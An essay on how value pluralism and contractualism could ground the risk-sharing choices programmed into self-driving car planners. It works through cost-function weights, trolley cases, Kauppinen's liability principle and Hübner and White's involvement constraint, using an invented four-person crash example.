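# Value pluralism and contractualism as bases for programming ethical decisions in self-driving cars

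## What a self-driving car has to be told about risk

A self-driving car does all the driving itself, at least within set conditions, with no human watching the road. On every trip, its software sets how much room it leaves a cyclist, how fast it passes a row of parked cars and when it turns across oncoming traffic. Each of these settings makes some people a little safer and others a little less safe. Engineers choose the settings in advance, so somebody has to decide by then how passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers will share the risk.

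Philosophers disagree about what the rules for sharing risk should be based on. Monists hold that all moral verdicts derive from one basic principle, such as minimising total harm. Value pluralists hold that there are several basic values or duties, none derivable from the others, so whoever writes the rules has to weigh them against each other. Contractualists hold that a rule is justified if each person, as an equal to whom others owe reasons, could accept it or could not reasonably reject it. Someone can be both a pluralist and a contractualist, because pluralism is about what matters, while contractualism is about what makes a rule justifiable to other people.

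Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, already provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). It operates in 13 areas in the United States, and its cars used freeways in five of them until November 2026, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). That month, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from freeways as an "imminent hazard" after three drove into a construction closure near Burlingame and another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, but its cars still operate on surface streets.

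The record on those streets is good. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers that covers 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. Waymo takes the human figure from police records and scales it up because nearly a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The comparison leaves out freeways. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the cars and their software keep changing, so the older miles are an uncertain guide to the present car. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million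 miles against 4.06 for human drivers.

Figures like these are mainly useful for deciding whether to allow self-driving cars at all. They don't show who should bear the remaining risk. A fleet that hurt a fifth as many people as human drivers do might still pass cyclists more closely than necessary, if the reduction came from preventing other kinds of crashes.

### How a planner scores trajectories

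The planner is the part of the software that turns sensor readings into a path. Real-time planners commonly use sampling, which means they generate many possible paths, test them, and keep the best (Barbera, Artuñedo and Villagra, 2026, *Waypoints Matter*). Published accounts describe research planners, and commercial software may well differ in detail.

A self-driving car first needs a prediction of where other road users may be over the next few seconds. A pedestrian at the kerb may wait or step out, so the prediction has to cover a range of possibilities. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) use a bell curve around each road user's expected path and predict two seconds ahead.

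The car then needs a set of trajectories, each of which is one possible path and speed for the next few seconds. The planner in *RACP* (2024) gets a useful variety by combining different speeds (holding steady, accelerating, giving way) with different positions on the road (keeping the lane, changing lanes, edging sideways). Barbera and colleagues allowed their planner 4,000 candidates for the next 60 metres, but most were unusable. When the target points were evenly spaced along the road, only about 400 to 700 candidates were valid on average.

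The planner then scores each trajectory with a formula called a cost function, and the car follows the one with the lowest score. The formula in *Autonomous vehicle decision and control through reinforcement learning with traffic flow randomization* (2024) has terms for smoothness, stability, the risk of hitting surrounding vehicles, and deviation from the intended speed and path. That planner makes a new five-second trajectory every half second, so the car drives only the first part of each one before the next replaces it.

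Choosing the weights on those terms is much of the ethical decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. It can pass at once, with two chances in a million of a collision, or wait eight seconds for more room and lower the chance to one in ten million. The car chooses the option with the lower total of delay in seconds plus *w* times the probability of a collision. If *w* is one million, the total is 2 for passing and 8.1 for waiting, so the car passes. If *w* is ten million, the totals are 20 and 9, so it waits. Whoever sets *w* decides whether a collision is as bad as one million seconds of delay, which is eleven and a half days, or ten million, which is nearly four months.

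The risk term in a real cost function has to put a broken wrist and a death on one scale, because risk is usually defined as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. The term also has to specify whose risk it includes. Tolksdorf and colleagues object that recent planners consider risk only from the car's own perspective. The ethics setting is the part of the software that determines whose risk counts and how much. Even a planner that counts nobody outside the car has an ethics setting, whether or not its engineers thought of it that way.

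Some planners contain no written formula of this kind. Engineers increasingly use neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples, and Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, warns that a philosopher who offers explicit principles may be answering a question that engineers are not asking. But engineers still have to make value judgements when they train a system. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, describes systems that learn by trial and error from a reward or cost signal. Engineers have to choose that signal, and the system cannot work out which outcomes count as right unless they have already specified them. Copying human drivers does not avoid the problem either. As Himmelreich points out, whether drivers yield to a pedestrian varies with the pedestrian's age, race and income, and a network that imitates drivers would learn to do the same.

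### Risk in ordinary driving

These choices about risk also arise in ordinary driving. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a simulated scene in which a learned driver with no ethical constraint moved to overtake a cyclist as soon as its estimate of the time to a collision allowed, leaving an uncomfortably small gap. A second driver, trained to limit the risk to others, stayed behind the cyclist throughout. This made the cyclist safer, but the passenger and anyone queuing behind lost time.

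Speed past parked cars raises a similar issue. The car's sensors cannot detect a child about to step out from between two vans, and driving slowly gives that child a better chance. Himmelreich discusses a similar case, a crosswalk with limited visibility, where braking hard improves safety but disrupts traffic flow. A human driver can judge by feel how much to slow down, but an engineer has to choose a figure. The right figure depends on how likely pedestrians are in that street at that hour, and on whether the driver close behind expects the car to brake. Braking harder for the pedestrian may slightly increase the risk to the people in the car behind.

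Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated an unprotected left turn at a T-junction, where a car crosses oncoming traffic without a signal to hold that traffic back. When the planner minimised only the car's own risk, the car turned before the other traffic reached the junction. When it minimised the risk to others, either alone or averaged with the car's own, the car stopped and let a vehicle through. Across 683 simulated scenarios, the averaged setting raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent compared with the self-regarding one, and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. These percentages may not carry over to a real street, because the researchers set by hand how well other road users could predict the car, and in the left-turn example the other vehicles did not react to it. Still, changing a single term in the formula seems to move risk from some people to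 others.

One human driver who turns left a bit sharply makes little difference to the accident figures, but a fleet's software makes the same turn in every car. The risk of each left turn is negligible, as Himmelreich (2020) writes in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, yet across a fleet the turns add up to a significant number of expected injuries, which a developer could avoid by sending the cars round the block. A fleet that gives half a million rides a week gives 26 million a year. If every ride included one such turn, and each turn had a one-in-a-million chance of injuring somebody (again an invented figure), allowing left turns would injure about 26 people a year.

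Damages in American tort law depend partly on the income that a victim's dependants lose, so a manufacturer that wants to limit its liability has a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. Himmelreich calls this incentive discriminatory. The law can also conflict with safety, because when the surrounding traffic is speeding, the safest speed may be illegal. *How Driverless Cars Think*, a 2018 letter in Issues in Science and Technology by two Carnegie Mellon philosophers, uses that example and concludes that the developer has to choose whether to put safety or the law first, since nothing in the technology settles it.

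### The trolley problem and its critics

Public discussion has mostly concerned a rarer kind of case, in which the car must hit somebody and the software selects whom. People writing about self-driving cars tend to call any such case a trolley problem, which is a loose use of the phrase. Philippa Foot, who began the discussion of trolley cases in 1967, compared a trolley driver with a surgeon who kills one patient to provide organs for five others. In the best-known case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people think the bystander may pull it. In another version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people think that is wrong, although here too one person dies and five live. Strictly speaking, the trolley problem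 is the puzzle of why people react differently to these two cases, as Nyholm (2023) explains in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*.

Himmelreich doubts that trolley cases can occur often. They require both a collision that nobody can avoid and enough control over the car to determine who is harmed. If the car's systems have failed, the collision may be unavoidable, but the car probably can't be steered towards anything in particular. Suppose instead that the car works perfectly and a pedestrian appears in front of it. At high speed, swerving into a wall might kill the passenger as surely as going straight on would kill the pedestrian, but the car has little room left to manoeuvre. At low speed, there is time for a choice, but the harms are unequal because the wall would only injure the passenger.

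Himmelreich presents this as a worry about what is technically possible and leaves the empirical question open. He also does not rely on trolley cases being rare, since rare events happen over enough miles and the software will do something when they do. The low-speed case is the weak point in the argument because it combines an unavoidable collision with a real choice. Himmelreich sets it aside only because unequal harms make for an untidy thought experiment, but unequal harms are what engineers normally deal with.

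Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that trolley cases could be relevant to the design of self-driving cars even if they never happened. He mentions a plausible real case, in which a bus swerves into the car's lane on a bridge and the car can hit either the bus or the side of the bridge, but he grants for the sake of argument that trolley cases never happen. They would be irrelevant only if no case could bear on the car's design unless it will occur, and that premise is false. No gas is an ideal gas, since real molecules take up space, yet the ideal gas law describes fairly well how pressure, volume and temperature are related in real gases. Similarly, a simplified moral case holds most things fixed so that one can tell whether a single feature of an act affects whether the act is permissible.

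In Keeling's example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will slide into the crowd and kill several people. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill one person and save the rest. Anyone who thinks that only avoiding harm matters must conclude that the car is required to accelerate. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, which suggests that the difference between doing harm and allowing it also matters. The example will not persuade readers who disagree about the motorcyclist, but it will help them identify what they disagree with Keeling about.

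Critics have also complained that trolley cases treat outcomes as certain, when in driving they are only probable. Roff contrasts the bystander, who makes one decision with a known result, with a car, which makes a long sequence of decisions on incomplete information. Keeling answers with the standard model of choice under risk. The chooser lists the possible states of the world (the pedestrian steps out or stays put), gives each a probability, gives each outcome a value, and picks the action with the greatest sum of probability times value. On this account, trolley cases help settle what the values should be, which has to be decided before calculating expected value is any use. Risk affects only how the values are combined.

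That is persuasive for outcomes, but it is less clear that every complaint about risk is a complaint about outcomes. A cyclist who rides home unhurt after a car exposed them to a large chance of death may still feel wronged, and Keeling has to account for that in the value his model gives to the uneventful ride home. He also agrees with the critics that trolley cases fail as direct inputs to a crash algorithm, partly because they assume the car has knowledge it will not have. He thinks they are useful for helping people work out which considerations matter, so that engineers can take account of them.

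### Four people and three manoeuvres

The following illustrative case uses invented numbers. A self-driving car carries one passenger, P. Two pedestrians, A and B, have stepped out in front of it against the signal. A cyclist, C, is riding lawfully alongside. The planner has three trajectories left: the car can stay in its lane and brake as hard as possible (BRAKE), steer into a roadside barrier (BARRIER), or swerve into the lane where C is riding (CYCLE LANE). For simplicity, risk here means the probability of death.

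| Trajectory | P | A | B | C | Total risk | Highest individual risk | Average gap between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRAKE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.81 | **0.40** | 0.265 |
| BARRIER | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.50** | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| CYCLE LANE | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.45 | **0.215** |

A planner that minimises total risk adds up the risks in each row and chooses BARRIER, which has the lowest total. The total is also the expected number of deaths, so if the same emergency happened a hundred times, about 50 people would die if the car always chose BARRIER, 57 if it chose CYCLE LANE and 81 if it chose BRAKE.

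A planner that prioritises whoever is worst off compares the largest figure in each row rather than the totals. This favours BRAKE, where nobody faces more than a 0.40 chance of death, although two people face that risk.

Someone who cares about equality might instead look at the differences between the four people's risks, averaged over the six possible pairs. Under CYCLE LANE, the differences are 0.03 between P and each pedestrian, 0.43 between P and C, 0 between A and B, and 0.40 between C and each pedestrian. They sum to 1.29, so the average is 0.215. The average is higher for BARRIER (0.25) and BRAKE (0.265), so on this measure the car should swerve towards the cyclist.

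Himmelreich would presumably ask how much control a car still has when it is moving fast enough that hitting a barrier would kill its passenger half the time. That is a fair question, and the case is an idealisation in Keeling's sense. The case also begins after the planner has chosen how fast to approach the crossing. The planner made that choice some seconds earlier, in ordinary driving, and it may have done more to determine these risks than any option the car still has.

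The three-way split also depends on the exact figures. If the barrier gave P a 0.39 chance of death instead of 0.50, BARRIER would come out best on every measure, with 0.39 for the total, 0.39 for the worst off and 0.195 for the average gap. Keeling sees no reason to assume that a car will be certain of each person's chances of survival, and in this case an error of about 0.1 in one probability can determine whether the measures conflict.

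All three calculations use only the four probabilities, so they would come out the same if A and B had been crossing with the signal, or if C had been the one breaking the law. CYCLE LANE puts the greatest risk on C, who was riding lawfully and would have been in no danger if the car had braked.

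## The case for several irreducible values

Many people would want the car to consider who was breaking the law, and most of them would also want it to consider how many people are likely to die. Value pluralists think both concerns are basic and neither can be reduced to the other.

W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher, set out the best-known theory of this kind in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross thought that people ought to keep their promises, make amends for wrongs they have done, return favours, see that happiness goes to those who merit it, help others, improve themselves and avoid injuring anyone. He did not claim the list was complete. He called these prima facie duties, a phrase he admitted was misleading because it suggests they only look like duties at first sight. Philosophers now usually say pro tanto. A pro tanto duty always counts in favour of an act, but another duty can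 outweigh it. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to help at the scene of a crash has done the right thing, but still owes the friend an apology because the promise counted.

On Ross's account, none of these duties derives from any other, and no formula ranks them. He thought that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them, but apart from a few such remarks he left the weighing to judgement. He also held that people can be certain of the duties themselves but never quite certain what to do when duties conflict. In the running case, a follower of Ross would count the duty not to injure C, the duty to protect A and B, and perhaps a duty of fidelity to P, whom the operator has agreed to carry safely.

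### Views with similar names

Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to a culture or a point of view. *Crowdsourcing a Moral Machine in a Pluralistic World* (2023) combines relativism with pluralism. It argues that a machine acts morally only if people within a particular perspective can interpret it as doing so, and that cars should therefore behave differently in different contexts. Ross was not a relativist, because he thought that the duty not to injure people holds everywhere, even though what will injure someone depends on facts that vary from place to place.

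On Ross's view, a pluralist weighs values because several things matter, and would still have to weigh them even if everyone knew the whole truth about ethics. This differs from hedging between theories. An engineer who is 70 per cent confident that only total harm matters and 30 per cent confident that only individual rights do might build a car that gives some weight to rights, but could stop hedging if a philosopher settled the question. Adam Henschke and Chirag Arora defend what they call a moral epistemic pluralism, according to the University of Twente's *UT philosophers Adam Henschke and Chirag Arora publish new article*. They argue that the design of complex technologies works best when designers acknowledge a diverse range of values, which a monist could also accept as a precaution against error.

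Reasonable pluralism is the political philosopher John Rawls's term for the lasting disagreement among reasonable citizens about morality and religion. The term describes what people believe, so it would apply to a country divided between two kinds of monist, even if one kind was right.

Some people would let each owner choose an ethics setting. At *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics*, a 2019 workshop in Prague held by the Karel Čapek Center for Values in Science and Technology, the legal scholar Giuseppe Contissa described an "ethical knob" that would let passengers choose between settings based on different moral principles. Arfini, Spinelli and Chiffi (2022), in *Ethics of Self-driving Cars*, would divide the decisions among national regulators, manufacturers and buyers. These proposals concern who decides, and a pluralist may well oppose them, since an owner could choose a setting that counts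 only one value. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, summarise a further objection by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller. A car that puts its occupants first is better for them whatever other cars do, so even owners who would have preferred everyone to minimise harm would eventually choose that setting. All of them would then be less safe than if the law had required every car to minimise harm.

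Saul Smilansky, a philosopher at the University of Haifa, uses the phrase normative pluralism for a more radical idea, which the ordinary case for pluralism does not require. In *A Hostage Situation* (2019), he described a life-and-death decision and argued that several contradictory choices in it are all morally acceptable. Ross would have said that the weightiest duty supported one of them, even if nobody could be sure which. Smilansky did not extend his claim to trolley cases, where he thinks nobody can rationally accept both options. *A Pluralist on the Trolley* (2022), a reply to him, argues that trolley cases support the radical view as well. Smilansky's talk on self-driving cars at the Prague workshop was followed by a chapter with the same title, *Autonomous Vehicles and Normative Pluralism* (2022). If crash decisions were like the hostage case, BRAKE and BARRIER might both be acceptable,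 and two manufacturers who programmed their cars differently might both be blameless.

### Where single principles go wrong

The argument for pluralism starts from particular cases. Any rule based on a single principle will, in some case, give a verdict that seems clearly wrong, and no one has found a deeper principle that explains all the exceptions people want to make. The best explanation is that several independent reasons matter, so a rule for cars has to weigh them. This is not a proof, since someone might still find the deeper principle.

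Some single-principle rules are easy to fault. A car that put its passenger before everything else would swerve into a bus queue to lower P's chance of death from 0.02 to 0.01. A car that always protected whoever was worst off would choose badly when more people were at risk. If ten people were in the road instead of A and B, and braking gave each a 0.40 chance of death, the car would brake because P would face a higher chance, 0.50, at the barrier. The expected number of deaths would be 4.01, against 0.50 for BARRIER.

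A car programmed only to obey traffic law would hit a child rather than cross a solid line into an empty lane. Legislators could add an exception for emergencies, but they would first have to decide what matters more than staying behind the line, and they could not learn that from the rest of the traffic code.

Hübner and White argue that a rule of minimising total harm needs constraints to protect people who are not involved in the emergency. They begin with the survival lottery, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Harris published in 1975. Everyone in a society has a number. Whenever two or more patients need organs and none are available, a computer draws a number at random, and doctors kill the person with that number and share out the organs. Fewer people die overall, and each member has a better chance of a long life, yet most people find the scheme abhorrent. Hübner and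 White argue that a car would be following the same logic if it drove into a pedestrian on the pavement, or into a roadside café, to save more people on the road.

They offer two accounts of what it means to be involved. One comes from Philippa Foot, who compared her organ-harvesting surgeon with a doctor whose limited supply of a drug could save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. Foot thought the doctor could give the drug to the five, because all six patients have only a claim to help. The surgeon's victim has a right not to be killed, and a right against injury generally outweighs other people's rights to assistance, however many of them there are. On this account, people are involved if they would be harmed without any intervention, and uninvolved if only an intervention would harm them. This suggests a rule against swerving into neighbouring lanes,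 pavements or buildings with people in them.

Foot might have objected, because she thought that the driver of a runaway trolley would be killing somebody on either track and should therefore kill as few people as possible. If a self-driving car is in the driver's position, people on both sides have a right not to be killed, so that right favors neither side. Hübner and White answer that the algorithm's designer is more like a bystander at the switch. That is debatable, because the designer also helped to put the car on the road.

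The other account avoids the problem by relying on Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that people can have stronger or weaker claims against harm. In one of Thomson's cases, five railway workers know their track is dangerous and get extra pay for it, while the person on the side track is a picnicker whom the mayor invited there with a guarantee of safety. Thomson thinks that if the mayor controls the switch, the mayor should let the five die. In traffic, this account treats people as involved if they have knowingly entered a place with moving vehicles. It treats them as uninvolved if they could reasonably expect to be safe where they were and get no benefit from self-driving cars. The corresponding rule keeps cars out of places where people are not taking part in traffic.

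In the running case, a car that minimises total harm avoids C only because BARRIER has the lowest total. If the barrier gave P a 0.60 chance of death instead of 0.50, CYCLE LANE would have the lowest total, at 0.57, and the car would swerve towards C. Foot's distinction would prevent this, since C is in no danger if the car brakes in its lane. But it is unclear whether P counts as involved, because P has a 0.01 chance of death under BRAKE. If P is involved, the car can choose whichever of BRAKE and BARRIER has the lower total, which is BARRIER. If the risk is too small to make P involved, P has the same protection as C, and the car has to brake. Hübner and White define the two groups without allowing for borderline cases, so a planner that uses probabilities would need a threshold of risk for counting someone as involved.

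Thomson's claims give C less protection. Hübner and White write that everyone already on the road or stepping onto it should arguably count as involved in this sense. The car could then treat all four people alike and would swerve at C if the barrier were dangerous enough. A cyclist in a marked lane could reply that they had every reason to expect to be safe there and that self-driving cars don't benefit them. Hübner and White don't choose between the two accounts. They aim to show that a crash algorithm needs some distinction of this kind. The café example supports that claim much better than it supports either definition.

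### Responsibility for the danger

Thomson's claims can also depend on how people behave. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen uses two cases to develop this into a principle about responsibility. In the first, three students racing each other home from a party jump over a wall without looking and land in front of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where a man is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks this would be wrong, even though one person would die instead of three. In the second case, the three people are marathon runners. Misleading signs have sent them off the closed route, and they jump a barrier into live traffic, reasonably believing that there is none. The driver faces the same choice, but Kauppinen thinks the driver should now steer towards the one person.

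The numbers are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on numbers cannot distinguish them. Kauppinen's explanation is that the students are liable to the harm and the runners are not. People who are liable to a particular harm have lost their right against it, though they may not deserve it or even be to blame. They become liable if they could have known that their action would create a real danger, could have done something else without an unreasonable sacrifice, and acted voluntarily. The runners could not have known. If the students had been fleeing a terrorist attack, they would not be liable either, because staying where they were would have required too great a sacrifice. Kauppinen argues that whoever can direct the risk should normally shift it from people who are not liable to people who are, ideally in proportion to their liability.

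It seems unfair for the man on the footpath to suffer for a gamble that the students took and lost, since he had not gambled at all. Kauppinen takes this idea from the ethics of self-defence and from theories of equality on which people should bear the consequences of their own choices but not of pure bad luck.

The same reasoning applies to the car's user. In another of Kauppinen's cases, a well-maintained self-driving car goes out of control through freak circumstances and can either hit a sunbather in a park or fall into a ravine with its user. The user has done nothing blameworthy but is slightly liable for choosing to travel in a heavy machine that might endanger others, while the sunbather is not liable at all. A human driver might be entitled to favour their own survival, but the programmer is a third party without that excuse and should by default direct more of the risk to the user.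 Because the difference in liability is small, Kauppinen suggests that the car could choose at random, with perhaps a four-in-five chance of endangering the user rather than the sunbather.

If A and B stepped out carelessly, they are the most liable people in the running case, P is slightly liable, and C is not liable at all. Kauppinen's principle rules out CYCLE LANE, which would move most of the risk to C, and favours BRAKE over BARRIER. A lottery would divide the risk more finely. If the car chose BRAKE four times in five and BARRIER otherwise, A and B would each have a 0.32 chance of death and P about 0.11. If A and B had instead crossed on a faulty walk signal, they would be like the lost runners. P would be the only liable person, and the car should steer into the barrier.

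The car would have to know which of these stories was true. It can detect the colour of a signal, but not whether a pedestrian ignored it, misread it or was running from somebody. Kauppinen thinks people are fairly good at such judgements and that cars won't be able to make them soon. This gives some reason to restrict self-driving cars in places full of pedestrians, perhaps by requiring human drivers to take over there. Kauppinen accepts that this would probably cause more accidents. Those accidents seem hard to justify given Waymo's record with pedestrians, and it is doubtful that a human driver with half a second to react judges responsibility at all. It may be better to accept that a car will sometimes get liability wrong, which Kauppinen allows if such errors are rare enough and the benefits large enough.

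### Whether the intuitions are reliable

All of this depends on intuitive judgements about cases. Derek Leben, a philosopher who has written a book on moral algorithms, concludes in his abstract for the Prague workshop that such judgements are systematically biased and an unreliable guide to designing moral machines. He cites experiments in which a person's gender, social status or race affected whom people thought a car should spare. The largest was the Moral Machine, an online study run from MIT.

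Pluralists do not have to trust every judgement, though. Ross treated the considered convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics, much as observations are the data of a science, and he expected some of these convictions to be mistaken. Most people will withdraw an answer once they notice that race has influenced it, but most still object to the survival lottery after thinking hard about it. Calling the influence of race a bias also seems to rely on the moral conviction that race ought not to matter.

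Leben answers this last point by deriving the irrelevance of race from a theory based on Rawls, in which facts about people matter only if they can affect the distribution of basic goods such as life, liberty and opportunity. Age can count because it may affect someone's chance of surviving a collision, but race can't. Leben therefore doesn't have to rely directly on a conviction about race, but he still has to give people a reason to accept the theory, and one of the better reasons is that it gives the right answer about race.

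Another reason for doubt is that people's survey answers seem to depend partly on where they imagine sitting. Hübner and White cite surveys by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues in which most people praised cars that would sacrifice their occupants to save more lives, but a majority said they would not buy one. Hübner and White also concede that they have no evidence that the public shares their view of uninvolved people, because existing surveys show only people who are already in the road or stepping into it. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (2024) acknowledges the Moral Machine's methodological limits but still treats public preferences as important to consider.

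The case of the lost runners is harder, because two critics of simple harm minimisation disagree about it. The man walking back to work is uninvolved on either of Hübner and White's accounts, so their constraint would protect him, but Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer towards him. At least one of these judgements is mistaken, and it isn't obvious which. The judgements about the café and the organ lottery are much more secure. One secure counterexample is enough to defeat the claim that only total harm matters, but not to establish a detailed list of weighted values.

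### Whether a deeper principle explains the exceptions

Monists can accept all the counterexamples and still deny that they reveal several basic values. Rule-consequentialists judge rules by their overall results, and judge acts by whether they follow the best rules. They can reject the survival lottery without appealing to rights, because people would live in fear if doctors might kill them for their organs. In a footnote, Kauppinen sketches a similar explanation of why responsibility matters. If the moral code ignored who had created a danger, people would have less incentive to avoid creating dangers, and more harm would result.

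The risks of swerving may explain a constraint on it even more simply. Rebecca Davnall argues that a swerving car may spin out of control, takes longer to stop and therefore hits harder, and may distract road users who were otherwise safe. A car with little information about the people around it therefore does best to stop as quickly as possible in its own lane. Hübner and White add that other drivers can predict a car more easily if it follows fixed constraints. They offer this as a practical advantage of their approach, but someone who cares only about total harm could adopt the constraints for that reason alone.

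Rule-consequentialism also fits software unusually well. Critics usually ask why anyone should follow the best rule on an occasion when breaking it would do more good. This question arises less often for engineers because they write one rule for the whole fleet instead of deciding case by case. But software also makes the exceptions harder to explain. Rule-consequentialists favour simple protective rules partly because people cannot learn complicated ones and tend to cheat when applying them to themselves. A car can follow a rule with hundreds of clauses and has no self-interest to bias how it applies them. The best rule for a fleet might therefore forbid driving at a bystander unless the sensors are very reliable and doing so would save many lives overall, which would allow some of what Hübner and White want to forbid.

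Pluralists can also test the explanation by removing the good effects it depends on. People who jump into a road without looking are already risking their lives, and they would hardly take more care if they learned how a planner divides risk. Even if the rule deterred nobody, it would still seem wrong to shift the risk from the students' race onto the man on the footpath. Ross made the same point about promises. Suppose that, with every side effect included, keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. Ross thought it obvious that such a small gain would not justify breaking the promise, so promises must matter for some reason besides their results.

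The running case is a less clean test. Its figures already include the danger of the car spinning or hitting harder, so if the barrier gave P a 0.60 chance of death, CYCLE LANE would have the lowest total even after counting everything Davnall mentions. The figures do not include slower effects, such as people giving up cycling because cars may swerve at them. A rule-consequentialist could appeal to those effects and might be right about them, but the pluralist would say that C has a complaint even if no other cyclist ever hears about the crash.

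Kauppinen thinks that sophisticated forms of consequentialism could accommodate everything in the responsibility account. They could count a bystander's suffering for someone else's recklessness as bad in itself. Formally, they would then have one principle, to bring about the best outcome. Pluralists can accept this without giving up their view, because the best outcome would still depend on deaths, violated rights and unfairly shifted burdens, which somebody would have to weigh against each other.

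T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is another possible source of unity. Kauppinen suggests that reckless people have a weaker objection to a rule that puts risk on them, because they had a reasonable chance to avoid it. This explains the difference between the students and the runners quite well. However, Scanlon allows people to object on various grounds besides their own welfare. His theory may therefore organise several basic reasons rather than replace them.

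In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben looks for a single purpose that unifies morality. He argues that human moral psychology evolved to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms, and that engineers should tackle that problem directly instead of simulating the psychology. He thinks the most effective solution is maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst-off person does best. The exceptions that impress pluralists would then be products of our evolved psychology, an older and rougher solution to the same problem.

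In the running case, maximin selects BRAKE and so protects C, but not because A and B were careless. If braking gave A and B each a 0.46 chance of death, maximin would make the car swerve at C, whose chance of death would be 0.45. Leben could accept that result and reject the contrary intuition. Whether he can justify this depends on whether cooperation is the whole point of morality or only the reason people first developed it. Evidence about evolution can help explain why people developed morality, but it does not settle whether they now have good reason to care about other things as well.

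### Whether a list of values can guide a machine

Even if several values are basic, a monist can object that a list of them is no use to an engineer. Ross left conflicts between duties to judgement, and a car's planning software has no judgement in his sense. If engineers weight the duties themselves, they can choose weights that give any verdict they like, and nobody will be able to show that they chose wrongly. A machine with principles selected from rival theories would have no settled basis for deciding between them. Leben's approach has an advantage here because he judges every algorithm by a single standard, how well it solves the problem of cooperation.

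Part of this objection is easy to answer, because engineers can exercise the judgement in advance and give the car a definite procedure. Hübner and White propose a "mixed" algorithm that would first discard any trajectory that endangers uninvolved people and then choose the least harmful of the remaining trajectories. Kasap (2025), in *Philosophical grounds for regulating the lawful operation of autonomous vehicles*, also recommends a hybrid, which would combine consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, with deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when their results are good.

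Kauppinen's procedure would first shift risk towards liable people. Where liability does not distinguish between people, it would minimise harm, counting only harms serious enough to be weighed against the worst one at stake. A driver should not permanently damage a cyclist's arm to stop a rockslide from crushing a thousand empty parked cars, however much the cars are worth. Kauppinen suggests sorting injuries into about five classes, from death down to damage to replaceable property. The car would try to prevent deaths first, and would consider serious disabilities only if the chance of killing anyone was negligible. If it could detect liability, a planner could carry out these instructions without any judgement of its own.

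Monists also need weights, because the principle of minimising harm does not determine how many broken wrists are as bad as a death. Leben's standard requires similar judgements, since an engineer has to decide what counts as a loss to each person before asking who is worst off. National constitutions often list several rights without deriving them from a single principle, and courts work out over time how the rights fit together.

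The complaint about arbitrary weights is more serious. Engineers can reduce the problem by publishing the weights in advance and using the same ones in every case, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards to excuse a particular crash. But consistency does not narrow the choice very far. In the running case, Hübner and White's procedure selects BARRIER if P counts as involved, while Kauppinen's selects BRAKE if A and B were careless. Engineers could apply either one consistently. Both would keep the car away from C, but they differ on whether P or the two pedestrians should bear the risk, and on Ross's theory, only judgement can settle that.

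## Turning several values into one decision

Engineers who weigh values in advance must express the result in a form that a planner can apply to hundreds of trajectories several times a second. They usually use a cost function that is a weighted sum, with one term for each value. They can also rank the values, set limits that rule out some trajectories, or train the software on people's verdicts about particular cases. These methods rest on different assumptions about how values are related, and pluralists have reason to be wary of some of them.

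### Ranking values

Under lexical priority, a lower-ranked value counts only when the options tie on every higher-ranked one. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word affects its place only if the first letters are the same. It suits people who think that no amount of comfort could justify any extra risk of death. But two trajectories almost never carry exactly the same risk. If safety came first, the car would drive very slowly to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision, and comfort would almost never affect what it did.

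Treating small differences as ties, the obvious repair, can fail in the running case. Suppose the planner first compares the highest individual risks, treats differences of 0.05 or less as ties, and breaks ties by total risk. BRAKE (0.40) beats BARRIER (0.50). BARRIER ties with CYCLE LANE (0.45) and wins on total risk (0.50 against 0.57). But CYCLE LANE also ties with BRAKE and wins on total risk (0.57 against 0.81). Each option loses to another, so the rule doesn't select one. The planner could instead shortlist every option within 0.05 of the lowest individual-risk figure and choose the one with the lowest total risk, CYCLE LANE. But if the brakes then failed, the shortlist would be CYCLE LANE and BARRIER, and the car would switch to BARRIER even though it had not been going to brake.

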